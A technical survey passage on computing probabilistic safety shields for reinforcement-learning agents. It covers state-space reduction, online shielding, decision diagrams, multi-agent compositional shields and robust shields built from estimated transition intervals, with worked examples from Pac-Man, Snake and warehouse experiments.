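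*Permissive Controller Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* (Dräger, Forejt and colleagues, 2015) solves such problems with mixed-integer linear programming, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, each action in each state has a variable that is 1 if the action is allowed and 0 if it is blocked. A typical constraint requires a state's risk value to be at least the average risk after each allowed action. A model with a million states and four actions per state would have four million of these 0-or-1 variables.

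The solver finds better controllers as it runs, so the designer can stop early and use the best one so far. The encoding is exact for controllers that assign a fixed set of actions to each state. For controllers that choose the set at random, Dräger and colleagues give an approximation with adjustable precision. They also show that in some stochastic models, no memoryless controller achieves the best score.

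Building a shield from logs avoids the NP-hard problem because it doesn't require finding the best score. The method tests one recorded choice at a time and keeps it if the risk of the whole run stays within the limit. In the 50-room example, this takes only 50 tests, but the result depends on the order of the rooms in the log.

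## Reducing the computation for large models

The methods described so far compute a risk for every state, and a realistic model can have more states than any computer can store. Designers can make the model smaller, split it into parts, or analyse only the part that the agent may soon enter. Most of these approaches reduce accuracy somewhat or weaken the guarantee.

### Why state counts multiply

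A state specifies the value of every variable in the model, so each additional variable multiplies the number of states by the number of values that variable can take. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, and 30 give about a billion. Adding agents also multiplies the number of states, because each agent can be in any position regardless of where the others are. Adding dimensions to a grid for a continuous system has the same effect.

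Jansen and colleagues tested their shields on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves Pac-Man through a maze to collect dots while ghosts try to catch him. In a maze with 180 positions, Pac-Man and four ghosts can be arranged in 180⁵, or about 1.9 × 10¹¹, ways. They move in turn, so the state must also record whose turn it is, which raises the number of states to almost 10¹². Recording whether each of 125 dots has been eaten raises it to about 4 × 10⁴⁹. For the classic maze, Jansen and colleagues report roughly 10¹² states without the dots and 10⁵⁰ with them.

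Having the ghosts move in turn adds states but reduces the number of possible outcomes per move. If four ghosts moved at once, each with three possible directions, every action would have 81 possible outcomes, whereas a single ghost's move has at most three.

### Leaving out what does not affect safety

The dots multiply the number of states by about 10³⁸, but a shield can ignore them. They don't affect where anyone moves or whether a ghost catches Pac-Man, so every risk is the same without them. In general, a designer can leave out a variable without any error if it doesn't affect the available actions, the probabilities for the other variables, or which states are bad. If the ghosts sped up once few dots remained, the shield would need to track how many dots remained but not which ones. This would multiply the 10¹² states by 126 instead of 2¹²⁵.

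The smaller model no longer contains the rewards, so a designer cannot use it for the linear programs in the previous section.

The designer also has to judge correctly which variables matter. In their 2025 review of shields, Könighofer and colleagues say that a drone's collision shield may ignore features such as temperature and destination. But if cold weather weakened the drone's motors, a shield that ignored temperature could allow dangerous actions. Pranger and Könighofer warn that deriving a suitable smaller model can take considerable expertise.

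### A separate calculation for each decision

Even without the dots, storing one risk for each of 10¹² states would take 8 terabytes. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by handling each decision separately. For each move available in each state where Pac-Man has to choose, a program builds a small model of the next ten steps and computes the lowest risk in it. The program needs to keep only that risk.

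This takes little memory, and several processors can share the work. Because the shield uses a relative threshold, the ten-step risks are the same as in one large calculation. However, neighbouring states have almost the same next ten steps, so the program repeats much of the analysis for each state.

The ten-step horizon keeps the models small. If Pac-Man and the ghosts each move one cell per step, a ghost more than 20 cells away cannot meet Pac-Man within ten steps, so the program can leave it out. As with any short horizon, the shield misses dangers that take longer to develop. But a long horizon would make the predictions less reliable, because Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations, and the errors in such estimates accumulate with every step.

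### Treating the ghosts as independent

Jansen and colleagues also compute the risk from each ghost separately. Their largest maze has 27 by 25 cells, so a model that tracks Pac-Man, one ghost and whose turn it is has at most 675 × 675 × 2, or about 900,000, states. They then combine the risks by the inclusion-exclusion principle, which for two independent events means adding the probabilities and subtracting their product. If a move has a risk of 0.1 from one ghost and 0.2 from another, the combined risk is 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.28.

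This calculation can underestimate the danger. Suppose Pac-Man is in the middle of a corridor and a ghost approaches from each end. Pac-Man could escape from either ghost alone by running the other way, so each separate risk is 0. The calculated combined risk is therefore also 0, even though the two ghosts together are certain to catch Pac-Man.

The error arises because each separate calculation assumes the best policy against one ghost, and there may be no policy that is best against all of them. If Pac-Man's moves never fail and the ghosts move independently, the combined figure is a lower bound on the true risk, but a shield needs an upper bound. To get one, the designer could choose a single escape policy and add up its risks from all the ghosts, though this bound may be loose.

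### Results for Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues computed the risks with the model checker Storm and measured the agent's performance over 300 training games for each maze. The agent gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. It lost one point per step and 500 for being caught. The last two columns show the result without a shield, followed by the result with one.

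| Maze | Ghosts | Model-checking runs | Construction time | Average score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 584 s | −360; 535 | 0.04; 0.84 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 1,072 s | −196; 254 | 0.04; 0.40 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 3,681 s | −221; −41 | 0.01; 0.07 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 19,941 s | −129; 340 | 0; 0 |

The times are for a single processor core. Four cores could reduce the longest time from about five and a half hours to less than an hour and a half. The number of runs depends mainly on the size of the maze. The largest maze has about 11 times as many cells as the smallest and needed 46 times as many runs. The maze with two ghosts needed slightly fewer runs than the one with a single ghost. Many of the models had roughly a million states, according to Jansen and colleagues, but an average run in the largest maze took only 0.07 seconds, so most models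 were probably much smaller.

With one ghost, the shield turned an agent that almost always lost into one that usually won. With four ghosts, the agent never won, although its score improved because the shield often saved it from being caught. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield with a ten-step horizon cannot stop three or four ghosts from encircling Pac-Man before it finishes the game. Treating the ghosts as independent may have contributed, since it hides this danger. The agent was also very simple, basing its choices on the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away.

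The second experiment tested a further simplification, shielding only the most critical states. The agent is a fork-lift truck that collects packages in a warehouse while other trucks move through the same narrow corridors. All the trucks must deliver their packages at one exit, so the crossings near it are the most dangerous. Without a shield, the agent finished its task in 16 per cent of the training episodes. Shielding the two crossings closest to the exit raised this to 31 per cent, and shielding eight raised it to 71 per cent. Shielding more than eight had very little further effect.

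Shielding only some crossings saves computation when danger is concentrated in a few places, but the agent has no protection elsewhere. The computed risks are also less reliable because they assume that the agent makes the safest choices later, when it can in fact choose any action at an unshielded crossing.

### Computing the shield while the agent moves

Jansen and colleagues computed the risks for all decisions in advance, including many that the agent would never face. In their 2022 paper on online shielding, Könighofer and colleagues computed the risks only for the next decision, while the agent was on its way to it.

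Suppose a robot can choose a direction only at crossings. When it enters a corridor, the program starts building a model of what may happen. Until the next crossing, the robot's path is fixed and only the other agents make choices. From the crossing onwards, the robot can choose too, and the model covers a further h steps. For each corridor that the robot could take next, the program computes the lowest risk of a collision. Each state records how many steps have passed, so no state can occur twice in a run, and the program can compute all the risks in one pass from the last step to the first.

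The program first calculates the risks before the robot arrives. The other agents' positions at arrival are still uncertain, so the program averages over the possibilities. If an opponent is equally likely to turn into the left or right corridor, and would certainly hit the robot if both entered the same one, each corridor has a risk of 0.5. Once the opponent has turned left, the risk is 1 in the left corridor and 0 in the right. Könighofer and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation after each of the opponent's decisions if time allows. The transition probabilities have not changed, so the program can reuse earlier results.

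The experiments used a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each player steers a growing line through a maze and collects apples. They measured 200 calculations for horizons from 10 to 29 steps.

| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 steps | less than 1 s | less than 1 s |
| 20 steps | less than 1 s | about 3 s |
| close to 30 steps | more than 10 s | minutes |

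In the worst case, the number of states in each model is proportional to h · l^(n_a + n_e), where h is the horizon, l is the length of the snakes, and n_a and n_e are the numbers of decision points that the agent and its opponent can reach within h steps. A longer horizon raises the exponent, so the computation time grows exponentially with the horizon. The length of the snakes mattered much less in the tests, although the number of states in the full game grows exponentially with it.

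The shield's calculations have no time limit, so the agent can reach a crossing before the shield has finished. It then has to wait or do something else that is known to be safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but a car on a motorway cannot. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method where the average time between decisions exceeds the average calculation time, but individual calculations can still finish late. With a horizon of 20 steps and corridors that take one second to cross, the result would sometimes arrive about two seconds late.

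An online shield avoids computing safe actions for states that never occur, but it may repeat the computation for states that occur often. An agent that makes 270,000 decisions during training and waits one second for each would wait 75 hours. Computing a table in advance in six hours would take less time, if the table fitted into memory. Online shielding is therefore more attractive when the environment is very large or changes often, and when the agent's movements take time anyway.

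Using a shield with a horizon of 15 steps, a simple learning agent never lost a game through a collision during training. After training, with the shield still active, it won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained and tested without a shield won 54.

A second experiment supports the earlier argument that a shield has to stay in place after training. Könighofer and colleagues trained neural network agents with rewards for winning, including by cutting off the opponent. An agent trained with a shield won 698 of 1,000 games after they removed the shield, while an agent trained without one won 870. Penalising the shielded agent for every blocked action during training raised its result to at most 776. With the shield active during the test games, all the agents won between 906 and 925.

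### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram represents the same information as a table with a separate entry for every state, but as a graph. To look up a state, a program starts at the top, checks one yes-or-no variable at each node and follows the matching branch until it reaches a leaf with the result. The diagram stores identical parts of the graph only once.

Suppose two robots move on 1,024 cells, so ten binary digits describe each robot's position. There are about a million pairs of positions, and a collision occurs when the two positions are equal. A diagram that compares the first digits of both positions, then the second digits and so on, needs only 30 nodes besides its leaves. A diagram that tests all ten digits of one position before the other needs a separate branch for each value of the first position, which brings the total to 3,069 nodes. The savings therefore depend on the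 order of the variables, and finding the best order is a hard problem.

PRISM and Storm can both use decision diagrams. These suit the search for zero-risk states particularly well, because a diagram of a set of states needs only two leaves, "in the set" and "not in the set". A diagram of risks needs a leaf for each distinct value, so it takes more memory than a table if almost every state has a different risk. Decision diagrams may therefore be small enough for a shield with absolute safety but too large for a probabilistic shield on the same model.

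Pranger and Könighofer's shielding library, TempestPy, doesn't use decision diagrams yet. It lists every state individually, which they say restricts it to small state spaces. They plan to add methods that avoid this.

### Exploring only part of a model

Often, most states of a model hardly affect the risk of the current decision, because the agent is very unlikely to reach them. Partial exploration therefore starts with only the current state and adds others as needed. As in interval iteration, the program keeps a lower and an upper bound on each state's risk. For an unexplored state, these bounds are 0 and 1.

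The program simulates runs from the current state. It chooses the actions with the smallest lower bounds and gives priority to next states that are likely and whose bounds are still far apart. After each run, it updates the bounds backwards along the path, and it stops once the bounds at the current state are close enough. It must also handle end components among the explored states, as interval iteration does.

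Suppose an action leads with probability 0.999 to an explored region where the lowest risk is 0.02, and with probability 0.001 to a region with a billion unexplored states. The action's risk is at least 0.999 × 0.02, or 0.01998, and at most 0.001 more than that. If the limit is 0.05, the shield can allow the action without exploring any of the unexplored states.

This approach keeps the guarantee but gives useful bounds only for the current state and states close to the simulated runs. If the agent enters an unexplored state, the shield must assume a risk of 1 or start a new exploration there. The method also saves little computation when many parts of the model are about equally likely and equally important. The Partial Exploration Tool (PET), named after the approach, also handles stochastic games, as Pranger and Könighofer note.

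Heuristic search, which comes from automated planning, explores models in a similar way but uses only one value per state. *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning* (Klauck, 2022) adapts one such algorithm, labelled real-time dynamic programming, to general MDPs. To find the lowest risk, the algorithm starts with the value 1 in bad states and 0 everywhere else. It then simulates runs, always choosing the action with the lowest current value and updating the values of the states it visits. It picks each next state from the possible ones with equal probability, so that it doesn't neglect unlikely outcomes.

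Klauck illustrates this with a model in which the first decision is between two actions. In the first run, the algorithm tries one action and finds that it reaches the target with probability at least 0.6. The other action still has the value 0, so the algorithm tries it in the second run and finds a probability of 0.3. The third run confirms this, and the algorithm stops. It does not need to return to the first action, because the values can only rise and 0.6 is already higher than 0.3.

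The algorithm stops when another update would change no relevant value by more than a small threshold. This is essentially the usual stopping rule of value iteration, so the computed risk can be too low. But the search also produces a policy that covers every state reachable under it. A designer could compute this policy's risk with a sound method and use the result as an upper bound.

Klauck reports that her tool, Modysh, is competitive with leading model checkers on established benchmarks and outperforms them on very large state spaces. Like partial exploration, Modysh's search gives a result for only one initial state, so a shield would need a separate search for each available action. Both methods are therefore better suited to online shielding than to building a complete table.

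### Dividing a shield among several agents

In Pac-Man, the shield controls only one of the agents. If it controls several, the number of actions multiplies as well. For example, five robots with four possible moves each have 1,024 joint moves. Because of this, and because each robot may see only part of the environment, researchers try to give each robot its own, smaller shield.

Dividing a joint shield is difficult because the safety of one robot's action can depend on what another robot does at the same time. Suppose two robots stand on either side of a narrow door. The joint shield forbids only both entering at once. If each robot is allowed every action that is part of some safe combination, both may enter and collide. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work that identified this loss of coordination.

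One earlier method starts from a joint action known to be safe and adds actions one by one, as long as every combination remains safe. At the door, it could start with both robots waiting and then allow the first robot to enter. It could not also allow the second robot to enter, so that robot would have to wait even when the first one did not move. The result is safe but depends on the order in which the method processes the robots.

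The 2026 method prepares several contracts instead. A contract assigns each robot a rule, and the rules must together imply the safety requirement for the whole group. For example, one contract might give the first robot priority at the door, and another the second robot. A program checks in advance that every contract is safe, so the robots can learn which one brings the most reward without putting safety at risk.

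*Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each agent's shield may rely on what other shields guarantee. In one example, a line of cars must avoid collisions. No car can prevent the car behind from hitting it, so no individual shield can prevent both front and rear collisions. But the last car's shield can guarantee that it won't hit the car in front. The shield for that car can then rely on this guarantee to rule out a rear collision, and guarantee a safe distance from the next car. The same reasoning repeats up to the front of the line without becoming circular.

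Suppose ten cars each have 20 possible speeds, with 50 possible distances between neighbours. The joint model has 20¹⁰ × 50⁹, or about 2 × 10²⁸, states. A model of two neighbouring cars has 20 × 20 × 50 = 20,000 states, and nine such models have 180,000 in total. However, the user has to supply suitable guarantees, because the method does not find them. If a guarantee is stricter than necessary, the shield restricts its car more than a joint shield would.

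A designer can also divide a model into regions and compute a shield for each. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) does this for an agent that cannot observe its exact state and knows only a set of possible states. A model with 37 states has more than 10¹¹ such sets, although the agent may never encounter most of them. If the agent may be in either of two regions, it can take only the actions that both shields allow. The shields may have few or no allowed actions in common.

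Dividing a model to reduce its size does not always save time. In one obstacle-avoidance task, it reduced the model from 37 to 26 states but increased the total computation time from one second to two. For models this small, dividing them can take more time than it saves.

These methods are designed for absolute safety. If some risk is permitted, a designer could divide it among the agents. For example, if each of ten robots has a total risk of at most 0.001, the probability that any of them has an accident is at most 0.01. But a robot that needs more than its share could not use the risk that the others leave unused.

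### What current tools can do

For small models, computing a shield is now routine. Rieder and colleagues timed it on a laptop for several standard test environments. In Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes, computing a shield without a step limit took on average 0.15 seconds for a 5 by 5 grid and 15.4 seconds for a 50 by 50 grid. For a car on a motorway, it took from 0.1 seconds for a lookup table with 358 entries to 50 seconds for one with 232,216.

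The cost of using a finished shield is separate from the cost of building it.

| Kind of shield | Work before the run | Work at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Table for all states | computing every risk, which can take from less than a second to hours | one lookup |
| Separate tables for each opponent | computing every risk in several smaller models | one lookup per opponent, then combining the risks |
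| Online shield | writing the model | building and solving a small model, which can take seconds or minutes |
| Decision tree | computing the table and then the tree | a few comparisons |

The decision tree in the last row reduces the memory a shield needs but not the time to build it. Rieder and colleagues converted finished tables into trees that test simple properties of a state, such as the distance to the nearest car. For the largest motorway model, a tree with 555 nodes replaced a table with 232,216 entries. They mainly wanted to explain the shield to its users, and used two kinds of smaller tree to do so. One tree, with 57 nodes, shows how dangerous a state is. The others, with about 45 nodes on average, show which actions the shield allows. The trees can be this small because many neighbouring states have the same allowed actions, even if their exact risks differ.

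Connecting a shield to a learning program has also become easier. MiniGridSafe, Pranger and Könighofer's collection of grid environments, generates the PRISM model automatically. TempestPy then computes the risks, using sound methods by default, and gives the learning algorithm a list of allowed actions at every step. The environment and the model match by construction, so the user no longer has to write a function that converts observations into model states. For other environments, the user still has to write the model.

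Pranger and Könighofer tested these tools on two small tasks and averaged the results over five training runs. In the first, an agent walked a slippery path next to lava. A shielded agent with a risk threshold of 0.01 or 0.001 fell into the lava only a few times during training. An unshielded agent learned to reach the goal reasonably well but kept falling in. In the second task, an opponent tried to catch the agent. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and reliably avoided the opponent, but the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it.

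The maximum workable size of a model depends on whether the designer can divide it. In their 2025 review, Könighofer and colleagues write that the best methods handle environments with billions of states, citing work by Jansen and co-authors. In the Pac-Man experiments, the safety-relevant model had about 10¹² states, but the individual calculations used models of roughly a million. If the agents interact too closely for the designer to divide the model, a tool that lists every state has to build the joint model, whose number of states multiplies with each agent.

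## Computing shields when the transition probabilities are estimated

The risk calculations so far assume that the designer knows the transition probabilities. In practice, designers usually estimate them from data, and the estimates contain errors. A program can allow for these errors by replacing each probability with an interval and assuming the most dangerous values in it. If a table of intervals would be too large, the shield can instead simulate possible futures with a learned model.

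### Why an exact calculation can still be wrong

Suppose a designer records 100 creeps at the crossing, of which 10 reach the goal. On average, one of the 100 should end in a crash, but the actual number depends on chance.

| Crashes in 100 creeps | Probability of this number | Estimated risk of always creeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.167 |

In more than a third of cases, the designer sees no crash and estimates the risk as 0. A shield would then allow creeping, whatever the risk limit. Exact arithmetic wouldn't correct this error, and a certificate would confirm the result, because both apply only to the estimated model.

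Choosing the action with the lowest estimated risk makes the problem worse. If a state has ten actions that each crash with probability 0.01, and the designer has tried each one 100 times, there is a 99 per cent chance that at least one never crashed, and the shield would treat that action as free of risk.

### From data to intervals

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, shows how far an observed frequency may be from the true probability. After N independent trials, the two differ by at most

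η = √( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. A model has many transitions, and all their intervals must be correct at the same time, so the designer divides the permitted probability of error among them. If the three outcomes of a creep share an error probability of 0.05, then η is about 0.049 after 1,000 creeps. With 10 observed crashes, the interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to 0.059, which is too wide to be useful.

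Hoeffding's interval has the same width for rare and common outcomes, although the frequencies of rare outcomes vary less. The Clopper-Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution and is much narrower here, running from about 0.004 to 0.020 at the same confidence. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use Clopper-Pearson intervals in their 2026 work on robust shielding. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose Hoeffding's inequality for its simplicity.

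When the error probability is divided among many transitions, the number of trials N needed per action grows only with the logarithm of the number of transitions. A model with 4,624 states and four actions has about 86 million transitions if every state can follow every other, but Hoeffding's inequality requires only about six times as many trials per action as it does for a single interval of the same width. However, the designer needs these trials for every action in every state.

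Data alone cannot prove that a transition is impossible, since an unobserved transition may just be very rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least some known minimum probability. If this minimum is 0.01 and the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed outcomes add up to more than 0.99, no other outcome is possible. Galesloot and colleagues and Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designer knows which transitions exist. The zero-risk set can then be computed from the transition graph without estimating probabilities.

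Both of these last two works centre their intervals on a smoothed estimate, which adds imaginary observations of every outcome. This weakens their stated confidence, mainly for small samples, because Hoeffding's inequality applies to the observed frequency. The printed formula in Brorholt and colleagues' paper also lacks the square root, which would make the interval in the example above far too narrow, with η = 0.0024 instead of 0.049.

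Even with correctly computed intervals, a shield's risk limit holds only with the stated confidence. If a shield limits the risk of an accident to 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence, there is up to a 5 per cent chance that the data were misleading and the limit does not hold. The overall probability of an accident is therefore guaranteed only to be at most about 0.06.

### Robust value iteration

An MDP with an interval for each transition probability is an interval MDP. Robust value iteration computes the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee for all probabilities within the intervals. It solves

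Q_rob(s,a) = max over P of Σ P(s') · V_rob(s'), with the sum over all next states s',

V_rob(s) = 1 if s is bad, and otherwise the smallest Q_rob(s,a) among the available actions.

Here P can be any probability distribution within the intervals for s and a. The upper limits usually add up to more than 1, so the program starts each outcome at its lower limit and gives the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until that state reaches its upper limit, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. It repeats this in every round because the order of the states can change as their values change.

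Suppose the designer of the crossing knows the probabilities for rushing exactly but has only intervals for creeping:

| Outcome of a creep | Interval | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Still at A | 0.86 to 0.915 | 0.90 | 0.875 |
| Goal | 0.08 to 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

About 1,000 observed creeps give intervals of roughly this size. The lower limits add up to 0.945, which leaves 0.055 to distribute. The worst case adds 0.015 to the probability of a crash, raising it to its upper limit of 0.02, and adds the remaining 0.04 to the probability of staying at A. The probability of reaching the goal stays at its lower limit of 0.08.

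In this worst case, the risk x of always creeping satisfies x = 0.02 + 0.90x, so x = 0.2. Rushing has a risk of 0.1, so it becomes the safer action. Robust value iteration starts with 0 at A and obtains 0.02, 0.038, 0.054 and so on. In the seventh round, creeping would give 0.104, so the algorithm switches to rushing and the value stays at 0.1. The robust risk of creeping once is 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.11, because the agent can still rush afterwards.

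If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the robust risks are upper bounds on the true ones. A shield that uses them is pessimistic, or robust. An optimistic shield uses the best case, in which always creeping has a risk of 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. The two shields can allow very different actions:

| Limit on risk | Allowed with the true probabilities | Pessimistic shield | Optimistic shield |
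|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | none | creep |
| 0.095 | creep | none | creep |
| 0.105 | creep, rush | rush | creep, rush |
| 0.12 | creep, rush | creep, rush | creep, rush |

With a limit of 0.05, the optimistic shield allows an action whose true risk is 0.091. With a limit of 0.095, the pessimistic shield rejects every action, although creeping is acceptable. If its fallback rule allows only the action with the lowest robust risk, the shield makes the agent rush, which is slightly more dangerous than creeping.

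More data would correct this, but it would take a lot because the two actions' risks are so close. If the observed frequencies equalled the true probabilities, the worst-case risk of always creeping would fall below 0.1 only after roughly 80,000 creeps.

PRISM and Storm both support interval MDPs. As with ordinary value iteration, the solver should return a sound upper bound, or its error could cancel the protection the intervals provide. The method assumes that the worst case can occur independently in every state. If the same slippery floor causes all the errors, this assumption is more cautious than necessary.

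### A shield from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of runs recorded under another policy, the baseline. Safe policy improvement aims for a policy that, with high probability, earns at least about as much reward as the baseline. One algorithm for this, SPIBB, copies the baseline wherever an action appears too rarely in the data. "Safe" here refers only to reward, so SPIBB can copy dangerous behavior from the baseline.

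Galesloot and colleagues add a shield, which they compute by building an interval MDP from the dataset and finding, for each action, the highest probability of a safe arrival that the agent can guarantee. The shield allows an action if this probability is above 1 − θ. They also apply the shield to the baseline, dividing the probability of its blocked actions equally among the allowed ones. The algorithm then improves the policy using only allowed actions.

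SPIBB and a second algorithm, DUIPI, were tested with and without the shield on four tasks, and each experiment was repeated 1,000 times. Three tasks had 26 to 64 states and a limit of θ = 0.2. The fourth was a Pacman maze with about 118,000 states and θ = 0.01. The intervals had an overall confidence of 90 per cent.

The shield helped most when data were scarce. With large datasets, the shielded and unshielded algorithms mostly reached similar returns. In Pacman, the ten worst of the 1,000 shielded runs earned more on average than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded algorithms learned from small datasets to avoid the holes but not to reach the goal, while the unshielded ones learned to do neither.

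Wider intervals can make the shield more protective than the designer intended. In some tasks, the shielded baseline earned less reward as the dataset grew, because the intervals narrowed and the shield allowed more of the baseline's poor actions. The best θ therefore depends on the amount of data.

The shield guarantees, with 90 per cent confidence, that every allowed action has a true risk of at most θ if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. The total risk can therefore exceed θ, as it can under the other state-by-state rules. The experiments do not rule this out, because Galesloot and colleagues judge safety by whether the return is negative. A policy can earn a positive return on average and still fall into a hole too often.

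### A worst-case risk allowance

The allowance shield described earlier limits the total risk of a run, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues extend it to interval MDPs. The agent still chooses an allowance for each possible next state, but the average of these allowances must now not exceed the current allowance under any distribution within the intervals. Each allowance must also be no lower than an upper bound on the robust risk of its state.

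At the crossing, suppose the limit on total risk is 0.15. A shield that tests each action separately always allows creeping, because creeping has a robust risk of 0.11. But an agent that always creeps has a worst-case total risk of 0.2. With the allowance shield, a creep from allowance q leaves at most (q − 0.02)/0.90 for the next visit to A. The allowance falls from 0.15 to 0.144 after one creep and to 0.106 after six. A seventh creep would leave 0.095, which is below the robust risk of 0.1, so the agent now has to rush at least some of the time. A shield computed from the true probabilities would let it creep forever, at a total risk of 0.091.

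Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the original shield's safety guarantee carries over if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Under some further conditions, the reward the agent loses by using the shield still shrinks to zero, but now both the intervals and the computed bounds must become exact.

Their program sets the allowances by raising all the computed upper bounds by the same amount, as far as the limit permits, so the agent can't choose each allowance freely. At the crossing, this rule also gives some allowance to the goal, where the agent doesn't need any, so the agent can creep only five times with certainty instead of six.

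The experiments tested the shield on two versions each of media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They compared shields computed from the true probabilities, from observed frequencies alone, and from intervals with 95 per cent confidence. A simulator supplied from 10 to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. At 20,000 samples each, the grid world with 225 states and five actions would need 22.5 million.

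The interval shields met the safety requirement in all the tests where the program could construct them. The shields based on observed frequencies often yielded high rewards but frequently missed the requirement when the number of samples was small or moderate. With few samples, the interval shields yielded lower rewards. In Pacman with slippery movement, the intervals were at first so wide that no policy could meet the requirement in the worst case. With more samples, the interval shields' rewards approached those of the shield that used the true probabilities.

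The measured safety is weaker evidence than the proof. Each evaluation used 15 episodes, and even if all 15 are safe, the risk of an unsafe episode could be as high as 18 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Fifteen episodes are far too few to check the strictest requirement, a safety probability of 0.99, though several of the other tasks required only 0.5.

### Learning the model during training

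A simulator that can start in any state makes it easy to collect samples safely. Brorholt and colleagues consider an agent that has no such simulator and must collect its data while it learns. Their program counts the observed transitions, and after every 1,000 episodes it re-estimates the model and computes a new shield with PRISM. By default, the shield is pessimistic, looks 100 steps ahead and allows actions with a risk of up to 0.05. Its fallback rule has a margin of 0.01.

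A pessimistic shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would correct it. An action the agent has never tried has a wide interval and looks dangerous, so the shield blocks it and the interval stays wide. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield in 5 per cent of its steps and choose at random among all actions. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent missed better routes in two of the five test environments. But unshielded steps can cause accidents, so the method cannot guarantee safety during training.

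Three ways to estimate the model were compared. One uses a single smoothed estimate for each probability, and another uses Hoeffding intervals. The default, linearly updating intervals, treats a starting interval as if it came from 5 to 10 earlier observations and combines it with the new data. These intervals narrow much faster than Hoeffding's but are not guaranteed to contain the true probability. For example, processing 10,000 creeps at once shrinks a starting interval of almost 0 to 1 to a width of 0.001. This is about the typical error of the observed crash frequency, so the interval often misses the true value.

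Brorholt and colleagues repeated each experiment 100 times. They measured each final policy's reward by simulation and computed its probability of an unsafe episode with PRISM. The next table gives both for the default estimator.

| Episodes between updates | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 14.94; 12.9% | −10.74; 9.7% | 78.71; 5.4% | −2.32; 0% |
| 1,000 | 14.89; 8.3% | 5.27; 4.5% | 57.05; 3.6% | 8.27; 3.9% |
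| 2,000 | 14.72; 7.0% | 6.06; 4.0% | 57.93; 3.6% | 12.92; 8.2% |

The agent has to avoid another plane in the aircraft task, and a predator, holes or a gravity well in the others. No single update frequency was best in every task. Some final policies exceeded the 5 per cent limit, and in the aircraft task the shield mostly used its fallback rule.

The shield still made a large difference in some tasks. In the gravity task, the unshielded agent earned a reward of 30.35, but 99.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With a shield based on the true probabilities, the agent earned 19.86, and 4.5 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. In most environments, training with the adaptive shield led to about as many violations as training with the shield based on the true probabilities.

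The horizon mattered most in a fifth task, where the agent chooses one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps. The more rewarding road carries a small risk at every step. With horizons of up to 75 steps, the final policy took this road, and 40.1 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. With horizons of 100 steps or more, it took the safe road.

Pessimistic shields did not produce the safest policies in the aircraft task. The agent soon found a mediocre route and collected a lot of data about it, which narrowed the intervals there. Unexplored routes then looked worse, even if they were safer, so the shield kept the agent on the route it knew. An optimistic shield allows almost everything at first and blocks an action only after the data show that it is dangerous. The agent therefore explores better but has little protection early in training. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with an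 optimistic shield and making it stricter later.

### Learning the states as well

All these methods assume that the designer knows the states. Automata learning instead constructs them from recorded runs. Tappler and colleagues start with a tree of all observed histories and merge histories that have similar futures. This produces an MDP with estimated probabilities, from which they compute a shield for a fixed number of steps. The shielded agent then collects more runs, and the process repeats. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* also learns an automaton during training, but without probabilities and for absolute safety.

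Merging histories can also cause errors. If the algorithm merges two histories after which the same action has different risks, the shield assigns the action an average risk after either history and may allow it where it is dangerous. Intervals around the merged state's probabilities do not correct this, because the error comes from treating the two histories as one state.

### Unknown continuous dynamics

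For a system with continuous states, the designer may have to learn how each action moves the system and then divide the state space into cells. Reed and Lahijanian (2024), in *Learning-Based Shielding for Safe Autonomy under Unknown Dynamics*, combine both steps in an interval MDP. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the next state and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A neural network first transforms the inputs to make the predictions more accurate.

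The intervals must cover the random noise, the error of the learned model and the differences between points in the same cell. Suppose a cell covers positions from 0 to 0.1, and the bad region starts at 0.4. The model predicts that an action adds 0.3 to the position, with an error of at most 0.02, and the noise is uniform between −0.05 and 0.05. From position 0, the system can reach at most 0.37, so it stays safe. From 0.1, the expected next position may be as high as 0.42, in which case the system enters the bad region with probability 0.7. The probability interval for the whole cell is therefore 0 to 0.7.

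Even with a perfect model of the movement, the interval would be 0 to 0.5 because of the cell's width. If the cells were very small but the model error stayed the same, the interval at position 0.1 would be 0.3 to 0.7. The designer therefore needs both more data and smaller cells to narrow the interval, but the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. Reed and Lahijanian's tests include a six-dimensional spacecraft system.

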